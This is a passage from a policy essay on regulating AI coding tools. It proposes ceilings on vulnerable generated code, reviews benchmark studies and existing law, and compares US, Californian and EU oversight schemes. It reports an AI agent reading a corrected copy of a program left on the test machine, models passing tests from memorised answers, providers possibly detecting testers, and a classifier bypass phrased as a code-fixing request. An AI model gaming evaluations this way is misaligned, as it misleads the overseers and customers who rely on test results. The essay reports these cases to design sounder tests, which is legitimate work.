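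A duty that covered every flaw in the program would be too broad, because a developer could become responsible for a million lines of old code after its agent corrected a spelling mistake. A fairer rule would count only attacks that work after the agent's change but did not work before it. Testers can check this by trying the same attack on both versions.

> The system shall deliver working code for at least W% of the scheduled coding tasks, and code that **introduces or exposes** a scheduled vulnerability for no more than F%. **The regulator shall set F separately for snippets, whole applications and changes to existing programs.**

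### Who is responsible

Three parties can affect whether the login page is safe. The company that trained the model can reduce flaws in every tool built on it, but may see only a request for one function, not the program around it. The company that provides the coding tool chooses the model, can read the whole program, and can scan and repair code before the user receives it. The firm that ships the product knows where it will run and can decide not to release it, but may not employ anyone who can judge the code.

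*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that such parties agree on who performs each security task and how each will attest that it has done so. That can work between large companies with lawyers, but the shop owner will probably accept the tool's standard terms, and Kemper points out that many software companies limit their warranties to avoid liability.

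The ceiling should therefore apply to the tool's provider, who controls what the user receives. If a model's code has too many flaws, the provider can switch to another model, which puts pressure on model makers. A model maker that sells its own coding tool, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, has both roles. A maker that only sells access to its model could be required to publish the model's results with a standard scaffold, so that tool providers can compare models. A firm that uses the tool should remain responsible for the product it ships. Otherwise, it could ignore a warning and then blame the tool.

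Open-weight models are less of a problem under this duty than under the uplift limit. An attacker benefits from removing safeguards that block harmful requests, but an ordinary programmer gains little beyond speed and fewer interruptions from removing a flaw detector. A developer that releases an open-weight coding tool can reasonably get credit for an included detector if it is on by default.

> Before release, after each material change and at least every M months, the provider of a coding tool shall show with 95% confidence that the tool, with its default settings, delivers working code for at least W% of the scheduled coding tasks and delivers code that introduces or exposes a scheduled vulnerability for no more than F% of them.

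### What existing law and guidance require

The Cyber Resilience Act has the closest legal rule. As worded in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025), it requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", based on a risk assessment and where the requirement is applicable. Under the text adopted in 2024, the rules on bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, and manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Most of the remaining duties, including the rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027.

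The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places the duty on the manufacturer, defined as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A firm that sells an AI-written app is therefore responsible for the app's flaws. The coding tool may also be a product, in which case its provider must make the tool itself secure, but the Act sets no limit on flaws in the code the tool writes for others.

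The Act also leaves a gap by defining "exploitable" and "actively exploited" but not "known". A flaw that a coding tool has just created is not in any public database, and a firm that never looks for it can say it didn't know. The Act's broader requirement of security appropriate to the risk weakens this excuse, and a detection duty would weaken it further, because a firm can hardly deny knowing about a flaw after the tool has warned it. The shop owner could ignore such a warning, but for a manufacturer under the Act, the warning would probably be a legal obstacle to selling the product. Some firms might respond by choosing tools that give fewer warnings, which is another reason to prefer a ceiling.

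Much vibe-coded software falls outside the Act. The Act doesn't cover websites that aren't part of how a product works, so it probably doesn't cover the shop owner's login page. It also doesn't treat open-source software as commercial if the manufacturer makes no money from it. A program that a hospital writes for its own staff is probably also outside the Act, because the hospital doesn't supply it to anyone else.

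Kemper adds that a firm could use AI to write its compliance paperwork as well as its code, including a plausible risk assessment that describes precautions nobody took. She calls this "vibe compliance". It is a good reason to test the code instead of reading the paperwork. Her own solution is manual review, which in September 2025 she considered the only way to get secure software. AI systems have since become much better at finding flaws, so a law that made manual review compulsory in 2025 might already be holding back better methods.

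NIST's voluntary guide covers how organisations build AI models and the software around them, but not how they deploy or operate AI systems. It treats AI-written and human-written code alike, on the grounds that developers should check all code for vulnerabilities before using it. This is sound advice for a company with a review team, but it doesn't help a shop owner who has nobody to check the code. NIST wrote the guide under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

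British officials have come closer to describing an outcome. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told a conference in March 2026 that AI coding tools must "not introduce or propagate unintended vulnerabilities". Taken literally, this allows no vulnerabilities at all, which no test could verify. If a tool delivered no flawed code in 300 tasks, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate of flawed code was below 1%. Horne said this in a speech, however, and was not setting a rule. On the same day, the NCSC called the present risks of vibe coding "intolerable" for many organisations and suggested using AI to review both human-written and AI-written code, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*.

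The United States had no general law on the cybersecurity of products when Kemper wrote. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophes, so they do not cover an ordinary flaw in a login page. None of these laws or guidelines requires a coding tool to detect flaws in its own output or limits how many flaws it may deliver.

At least one exercise has explored how outsiders might check such a duty. Fathom's *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a one-day role-play of independent verification that Fathom held with the AI research lab Transluce, with vulnerable code as the first of two test cases. The participants included specialists in cybersecurity, machine learning and tort law. The short account gives no results, so it doesn't offer a test that a regulator could adopt.

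### The conflict with the uplift limit

A model that can find subtle flaws in its own code can also find them in other people's. According to Anthropic, the bypass of Claude Fable 5 that alarmed officials in June 2026 was a request to read a codebase and fix its flaws. A user might ask a coding tool to do the same thing, and a strict detection duty would require the tool to do it well.

Anthropic intends Fable 5's safety classifiers to allow fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities, but to block searching for ones that usually only top experts can find. A coding tool built on Fable 5 might therefore be unable to look for the subtlest vulnerabilities in the code it generates.

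The uplift limit counts only help beyond the baseline tools, which narrows the conflict. Finding a flaw that free tools would also find adds little or no uplift. Those flaws are also the most urgent to remove, since any attacker can find them. A regulator could therefore use the same list of baseline tools for both standards and set a much lower ceiling for flaws that those tools detect. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says Fable 5 should be free to find and fix what many other models can find.

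But free tools improve, and software stays in use for years. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so attackers may be able to find a flaw next summer that no free tool can find today. Users therefore need some protection against subtler flaws, and a drafter can provide for it in several ways.

One option is to let the tool search only the user's own code. But ownership is hard to prove, because a copy of an open-source program looks the same whoever uploads it. A provider could instead limit the search to code that its tool has just written, which it can record. An attacker could then ask the tool to translate someone else's program into another language, so the whole program would count as newly written. Many mistakes in the program's logic would survive the translation, and Anthropic lists translating code into safer languages as a benign use. Limiting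 the search to new code would also stop an agent from noticing that its change exposes an old flaw.

Verified access would reserve the strongest detection for customers who can show they have authority over the code. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes how many companies already use offensive techniques on their own applications before launch and pass the flaws to their developers. These companies would qualify. The shop owner, who is least able to spot a flaw, would get the weaker detector.

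Vetting also achieves less if attackers can get the same capabilities elsewhere. Fathom's *Project Glasswing is the Diagnosis, Not the Solution* notes that Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders was voluntary, and that Anthropic expected others to make similar capabilities widely available within six to eighteen months. Resilient Cyber reports that the security company AISLE tested eight models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a leading discovery by Claude Mythos. All eight detected it, including a small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. This suggests that restricting the best models won't keep every such flaw from attackers, although recognising one known flaw doesn't prove that a small model would have discovered it unaided.

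A tool could also repair flaws but refuse to write exploits, as Anthropic intends for Fable 5. Attackers would then have to do a difficult stage of the attack without its help. However, a repair shows an attacker where the flaw was, and Anthropic acknowledges that people can sometimes build an exploit from a patch, which is the task ExploitBench tests. A tool that doesn't try exploits is also less able to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, so it will probably raise more false alarms.

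For new code, the provider can avoid much of this by repairing flaws before the user sees anything. The shop owner receives a finished login page, with no earlier version to compare it with and no list of what was wrong. A strong detector can even test exploits, as long as they stay on the provider's own computers. Repairing flaws first doesn't work for existing programs, including ones that a user submits for translation, because the user can compare the result with the original. It also requires the provider to control the detector, which rules it out for open-weight tools.

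The final clause can treat new and existing code differently:

> Before release, after each material change and at least every M months, the provider of a coding tool shall show with 95% confidence that the tool, with its default settings, delivers:
>
> - for at least W% of the scheduled coding tasks, working code;
> - for no more than F% of the tasks, code that introduces or exposes a scheduled vulnerability;
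> - for no more than G% of the tasks, code that introduces or exposes a scheduled vulnerability that the baseline tools can find.
>
> When the tool works on an existing program, it shall also tell the user about scheduled vulnerabilities that the baseline tools can find in the parts it reads. The provider may withhold information about subtler vulnerabilities, and any exploits, from users whose authority over the program it has not verified.

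G should be much lower than F. An agent that notices a subtle old flaw in an unverified user's program may stay silent, which will sometimes leave an honest owner exposed. If the agent's own change would let an attacker reach that flaw, the agent can make the change another way or refuse. Too many refusals would take the tool below W.

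## Testing whether a code generator meets the duty

The clause on coding tools limits vulnerable code to F% of tasks for any scheduled flaw, and to a lower G% for flaws that free tools can find. To apply these limits, a tester has to choose the tasks and decide how to recognise a flaw. Published studies suggest that these choices can affect the result as much as the tool being tested does.

### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

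Pearce and colleagues made one of the first measurements in 2021. They tested GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the user types, and found that about 40% of its security-relevant completions were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

Newer studies test agents on larger tasks. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the code for 186 features from open-source Python projects and asked agents to write it again. Hidden tests checked whether each feature worked and whether it contained a security flaw that the project's programmers had once introduced and later fixed. The agent that most often produced working code, built on Claude 4 Sonnet, did so on 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8%.

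Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, tests newer models on tasks from the same collection. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code that worked for 87.2% of the tasks and code that both worked and was secure for 37.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1% (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

Wu and colleagues made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities: write a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project from scratch. Six leading agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was tested and was also used to help write the test, although its results were in the middle of the group.

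The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which also sells security products, gives an average security pass rate of 56%, barely above the 55% in the company's first report. But on Endor Labs' tasks, the secure share nearly doubled from 19.6% for Fable 5 to 37.4% for Fable 5.1. An average over many models can hide progress by the best ones. Veracode gave 11 new models 80 tasks, and six of them scored between 50% and 53% while GPT-5.5 reached 68%.

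The secure share can vary even more for a single model. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), researchers removed security-critical pieces of real C and C++ programs and asked agents to fill the gaps. They ran each task twice, once when similar code elsewhere in the program was sound and once when it was flawed. The table compares their results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the same model's results in two other tests.

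| Test | Conditions | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Compagna | Python features; the prompt asks for good security practice | 20.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks in seven languages; the prompt does not mention security | 24.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | The same tasks with a one-sentence security reminder | 46.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | Gaps in C and C++ programs with flawed similar code | 42% |
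| Sun and colleagues | The same gaps with sound similar code | 91% |

In the last two rows, "working" means only that the program builds, which is an easier test than the others use.

### Why the rates differ

Most of these tasks come from places where a programmer once made a mistake. Wu and colleagues also favoured vulnerabilities with larger fixes in larger projects. This is a sensible way to find out what a tool gets wrong, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary customers receive vulnerable code. If one request in twenty resembled these tasks, and the tool delivered vulnerable code for 75% of those and none of the rest, its overall flaw rate would be 3.75%.

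A code generator's average score also depends on the mix of flaws tested. In Veracode's tests, models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time but cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a hostile script, 15% of the time. A tester could therefore produce almost any average between those figures by changing the proportions of the two flaws. Wu and colleagues found that agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts produced working, secure code, and worst on exposure of private information, where 0.7% did. They suggest that checking the size of an input is part of writing careful code, but an agent can't tell from the code which data a page is allowed to reveal.

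A reminder about security can help some models a lot. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities", which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure share by 21.5 percentage points and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by only 1.1. A provider can add such a sentence to the tool's default instructions at almost no cost, and any improvement counts under the clause because the tool is tested with its default settings. More elaborate instructions can make code more secure but less likely to work. When Zhao and colleagues had an agent list the likely weaknesses before writing, its secure share rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but its share of working code fell from 57% to 50%. The minimum for working code, W, guards against such a drop.

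Tests of snippets and tests of whole applications are also hard to compare. Longer programs have more chances to contain a flaw, yet Wu and colleagues found that the share of secure solutions stayed level or rose when agents had to write more code. They think an agent filling a small gap tends to follow the flawed design around it, while one building a whole module can choose its own checks. But they tested for the same known vulnerability at every size, so they didn't count other flaws that a longer program may contain. Their result therefore doesn't justify testing only snippets.

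Surrounding code and software can also affect the score. Sun and colleagues found that, across five models, the secure share averaged 35.4 points lower when the surrounding code was similar but flawed than when it was similar and sound. The gap averaged only 7.8 points in a separate test where the neighbouring programs were independent web applications that the agent didn't need to read. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, asked two agents to build the same web application and ran 33 attacks on the results. The scores depended mostly on the web framework, the ready-made software on which the application ran. A provider could meet the duty partly by making its tool choose safer frameworks, so the tester shouldn't dictate the framework unless the customer did.

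The scaffold affects results even on ordinary coding tasks. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a small version of GPT-5.4 solved 38.3% of tasks with a basic command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. A model's score is therefore a poor substitute for testing the tool that customers use.

Finally, the result depends on who or what judges the code:

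- A static analyser reads the code without running it and looks for suspicious patterns. It is fast and cheap, but it can flag code that no attacker can reach and miss a mistake in the program's logic.
- A working exploit attacks the running program. If the attack succeeds, the flaw is real. If it fails, the program may still have flaws that the testers didn't try to exploit, so this method tends to understate the flaw rate.
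- A human reviewer can notice that a page reveals too much, even if no tool has a rule about it. But reviewers are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.

A working exploit is the best evidence of a violation. Human reviewers are most useful for examining a sample of the programs that survived the attacks.

### What detectors achieve

A provider can lower its flaw rate by checking code before delivering it. Sun and colleagues asked agents to review C and C++ code in which the agents had just introduced a vulnerability. The agents identified it in 69.9% of cases, so a second look could remove many flaws left by the first attempt. But all the code in this test was flawed, so the test measured recall and not the false-positive rate.

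An agent can easily find more flaws by flagging every possible one. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent that listed likely weaknesses named 7.2 types per task on average, although the typical task involved only about one. About one in ten of its suggestions was right, and it still missed at least a third of the relevant types.

Finding and repairing a flaw is harder than recognising it. On the 353 tasks in *SecProbe* (2026), GLM-5.3 had the highest rate of complete success, at 28.33%. Kimi K3 had the highest average score because the average gave credit for partial repairs. A legal test should count only complete successes, since a half-repaired login page may still let an attacker in. The security company Wiz also reports success rates instead of false-alarm rates. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 49.4% of the code-vulnerability tasks in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*.

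Detectors can also combine language models with older techniques. From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source software without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call it the largest competition to date for such systems. One finalist team reports in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that the final had three unscored rounds and one scored round, and that finalists had to publish their systems.

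That last rule matters for the detection duty because a published system belongs on the list of baseline tools if attackers can obtain and afford it, and the flaws it finds then fall under the lower ceiling, G. The regulator would still have to measure the system's recall and false alarms on AI-written code, because the competition used existing open-source projects.

Checking generated code for security can cost more than generating it. Endor Labs spent $672 running Fable 5.1 on its tasks, or about $10 for each secure result. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that human review of the same run would cost about $7,800, because someone would have to read all the code to learn which parts were secure. Endor Labs sells products that reduce this work, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But even a quarter of that would be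 almost three times the cost of generating the code.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

A detector with good recall can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 functions, 50 of them flawed, and a detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The detector flags 40 of the flawed functions and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30%, are correct.

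In general, if a share $p$ of the code is flawed, recall is $r$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of warnings that are right is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The same detector looks very different on different collections of code.

| Flawed functions in 1,000 | Found | Missed | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 640 | 160 | 20 | 97% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
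| 10 | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |

The first row resembles a benchmark on which most code is vulnerable. A company could truthfully advertise that 97% of its detector's warnings on such a benchmark were right, although most of the warnings would be wrong for customers with better code. The table also shows that warnings become less reliable as the code improves, even if the detector stays the same.

The false-positive rate in the middle row would have to fall from 10% to about 4% for half of the warnings to be right. At 10%, a programmer who takes 15 minutes to check each warning will spend about 24 hours on false alarms and 10 on real flaws.

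A provider can spare its customers this work by investigating the warnings itself. If it repairs the 40 flawed functions without adding new flaws, the customer receives 10 flawed functions in 1,000, or 1%. The provider would also spend computing time on the 95 false alarms and might break some working code while trying to fix them, which would count against W.

### How many programs to test

A long run of sound programs can show that a tool's flaw rate is probably below a limit. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of finding no flaw in $n$ randomly chosen outputs is $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5%:

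$$0.99^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 outputs with no flaw. If one is flawed, the required sample grows to 473. The tester has to choose the sample size in advance, as with the number of runs in an uplift test.

A good tool can easily fail such a small test. If its true flaw rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 flawless outputs in a row. A provider with such a tool should ask for a larger test that allows a few flaws.

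The figure of 299 also assumes that the checker misses nothing. If it finds only a share $r$ of the flaws, the condition becomes

$$(1 - 0.01r)^n \leq 0.05.$$

The tester needs 373 outputs without a detected flaw if the checker catches 80% of flaws, and 427 if it catches 70%. This correction works only if the checker has a known chance of catching each flaw. If it can't detect pages that reveal private data, testing more outputs won't find that flaw.

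False alarms distort the result in the other direction. A checker with a 1% false-positive rate would have a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 299 sound programs, so even a perfect code generator would almost always fail. Someone therefore has to confirm every reported flaw.

The outputs must also be a random sample. If all 299 come from ten customers with similar projects, the tester learns little about what other customers receive. The tester could instead choose 299 customers at random, with heavy users proportionally more likely to be chosen, and take one request from each.

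### A test protocol

The tasks should come from real use. The tester can draw requests at random from the tool's records and remove private details. The tester also has to record the conditions that determine whether code counts as vulnerable, such as who can reach the program, but the tool should see only what a customer would have written. For example, telling the tool that criminals will attack the login page gives it a warning that a shop owner would not have thought to include. A random sample may miss rare but serious flaws, so the schedule should add a separate set of risky tasks with its own ceiling.

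A provider could bias the sample by removing difficult requests from its records. To catch this, the tester can open ordinary accounts, send some requests and check that they appear in the records. The tester can also check that the number of recorded requests matches the provider's billing data.

The tasks should be secret and new, because models memorise published code. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% for security on Endor Labs' tasks, but 32.4% when the company stopped counting solutions that the model had apparently memorised. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes the evidence of memorisation, such as long comments that match the original fix word for word. It also reports that an agent read a corrected copy of the program that the testers had left on the machine.

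Compagna admits that human programmers rely on memory too. A customer who receives secure code has no reason to mind where it came from, but a score inflated by memory doesn't reliably predict how the tool will handle a program nobody has written before. Memory can also lead a model to repeat security flaws. Wu and colleagues found Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reproducing the original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

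If a provider trains its model on leaked tasks, the model's score should drop sharply on fresh ones. Endor Labs also keeps a few trap tasks whose tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, so a model that passes them has probably seen the answer. A provider might also recognise the tester's account and give it a more careful version of the tool. The tester can detect this by sending the same tasks from ordinary accounts and comparing flaw rates, running times and computing costs.

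Each program should face functional and security tests together. As Wu and colleagues point out, an agent that writes nothing passes every security test. Their checks on the tests themselves are worth copying:

- the original vulnerable program must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests;
- the repaired program must pass both;
- a task with the code still missing must fail overall;
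- the vulnerable program with the repair pasted in as comments must fail the security tests.

The last check is useful because programs could pass some earlier tests by containing the right comments, which led Wu and colleagues to reject those tests. Compagna found another mistake in the scoring of Endor Labs' tests. The software allowed a few failed tests in total, so a program could fail the one security test that mattered and still pass.

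A tool could also learn to block the particular attacks that testers use and leave the underlying flaw in place. For example, its code might reject a forbidden file path written one way but accept the same path in another encoding. Sun and colleagues ran several encodings of such an attack against every relevant program, which can expose a tool that blocks only the familiar ones. Selective refusal would instead show up as a shortage of working code on tasks that involve passwords or payments.

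The last part of the protocol compares the tool with professional programmers. A regulator can enforce a ceiling without this comparison but may choose a bad value for F. If programmers deliver vulnerable code for 10% of the same tasks, an F of 2% could take a tool with a 5% flaw rate off the market and send its customers to people who deliver vulnerable code twice as often.

Fable 5.1's 37.4% failure rate on the features collected by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show whether the tool is better or worse than people at ordinary work. Human programmers originally wrote a vulnerable version of every feature in the collection, so the human failure rate is 100% by design.

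A fair comparison would give programmers the same requests, hide the tests from them too, and keep the judges from knowing who wrote each program. The programmers could use ordinary software tools but not AI. As in an uplift trial, distinguishing a 20% rate from a 25% rate would take about 1,090 programs from each side. The regulator should therefore probably run this comparison once every few years instead of for each product.

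A provider that paid for the study could hire inexperienced programmers or give them too little time. This would probably show up as a low share of working programs, and the study's report should state the programmers' experience, pay and hours. Even an honest study requires a choice of whom to compare with the tool. Without AI, the shop owner might hire a professional, write the page alone, or have no page.

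The schedule could turn the protocol into a rule:

> The tester shall draw at least N coding tasks at random from records of the tool's use, rewrite them so that no published code solves them, and keep them secret until the test ends. The tester shall run functional and security tests on every program the tool delivers, and confirm each reported flaw with a working attack or a second reviewer. The tester shall use programs with known flaws to estimate the checker's recall for each scheduled type of flaw, and have people review a random sample of the programs that pass. The tester shall allow for missed flaws when calculating whether the tool meets F and G.

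If the limit F is 1%, and a checker that catches 80% of flaws finds none in the sample, N would be 373 programs. Setting F at 5% would reduce N to 74, but the regulator would then be accepting up to one vulnerable program in twenty.

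## Who sets, tests, enforces and updates the standard

Someone must choose the numbers for the uplift limit and the ceiling on vulnerable code, run the tests, and act when a system fails. Governments have tried or considered several ways to divide this work. Under a US executive order, an intelligence agency applies a secret threshold to models that developers submit voluntarily. In a regulatory market, a government would set the required result and license private companies to test for it. In the European Union, developers set their own risk levels, and a public office can reject those levels, test the models and fine the developers.

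### A classified threshold in the United States

The US arrangement comes from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

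A developer can ask for this assessment but doesn't have to. If its model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or compulsory approval before release.

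Crossing the threshold therefore triggers early access, but the model can still go on sale. The order also doesn't mention a baseline. Unless the classified benchmark includes one, a model could cross the threshold because of capabilities that attackers can already get from free tools.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but did not release the document, the metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials would not say who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished in September, and neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results or who took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The little that is public comes from participants and leaks.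 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive". Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relays a report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers.

Developers can't plan for a threshold if they don't know what it is. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the government will share assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding, and that developers have little ability to challenge a designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

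The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. A&O Shearman warns that a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny. The order does not change export controls, and Wilson Sonsini considers designated models strong candidates for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government applied such controls to two Anthropic models.

The civilian testing centre, CAISI, has become less visible. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

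Trump has added a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, and an external auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they later agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027. These promises concern management, so an auditor could confirm that a company had kept them all without learning how much its model helps attackers. A limit on that help could still come from the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches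 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

The regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark propose would leave less of the work to officials. Each developer would have to hire a licensed private regulator but could choose which. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the result the government set, and could lose their licences if they failed to achieve it. For the uplift limit, the government would publish the type of attacker, the tasks and the value of X. One regulator might then run trials with people, while another might rely mostly on simulated networks.

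Competition could also reward leniency, because a developer may prefer the verifier most likely to pass its product. The government can catch a lenient verifier only by checking its results, but even honest verifiers' results vary by chance. In trials like the earlier example, with 100 people in each group, two competent verifiers testing the same system would get estimates at least ten points apart nearly one time in five. A better check than comparing estimates is to give every verifier a case with a known answer, such as a set of programs with planted flaws, without telling them which case it is.

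California's SB 813 first proposed something close to a regulatory market, in which the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI systems. Those bodies would have needed a plan for specific dangers, including cybersecurity threats (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). By July 2026 the bill instead called for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026)). Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state's duty to write standards, which the software trade group BSA welcomed.

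Governor Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on 9 September. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them and convene working groups on standards. Organizations applying for approval propose their own benchmarks and methods. No company has to hire a verifier, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

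California will approve verifiers under the law, but the law sets no cyber outcome for them to verify. It mentions cybersecurity twice, once as a lapse that could lead a verifier to lose its approval and once as a reason to redact a report. The audits it defines assess a company's internal controls and processes.

The law may still be useful, because a state that wanted to enforce an uplift limit in 2029 would need competent testers by then. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes industry groups that called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. But a company that expects to fail an audit can choose not to hire an auditor.

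### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make verification compulsory for large developers. Developers would have to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted records. The federal testing centre would review the audits and could refer a developer to the attorney general. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

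The verifier would check whether a developer complied with the Act and whether its plans for managing risk were adequate. This is stronger than SB 813, but it still regulates how developers manage risk and sets no maximum uplift.

The draft led to a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead keep state laws that give people stronger protection, but no new bill text had appeared a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

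Obernolte said House Republicans hoped to pass their AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The bill would give the federal testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its present budget. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they have little reason to accept weak terms in December. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on the most advanced models have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

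### The EU's AI Office

The European Union's enforcement powers are the strongest among these arrangements. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

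These powers support a weak standard, since developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice still choose their own capability levels. The AI Office can reject a level that is too lenient, but it then has to argue with each developer. A published X would let the AI Office avoid those arguments and treat competitors alike.

| Arrangement | Who sets the result | Who tests | What is public | What follows failure |
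|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies, in secret | The government, if the developer agrees | The order, but not the threshold or results | Early government access, if the developer agrees |
| Regulatory market | The government | Licensed private companies | The required result | Penalties for the developer; loss of licence for a bad verifier |
| SB 813 | Nobody | Approved verifiers, if a company hires one | Criteria for verifiers | Nothing automatic |
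| Great American AI Act draft | The Act sets duties; developers write risk plans | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | Summaries of findings across developers | Possible referral to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, subject to the AI Office | The developer; the AI Office can also test | The Act and the Code | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw; fines |

A government could combine these approaches. It could publish the required result, as in a regulatory market, have licensed verifiers do most of the testing, and reserve for itself the powers the EU has to repeat a test and withdraw a product.

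### Secret and public tests

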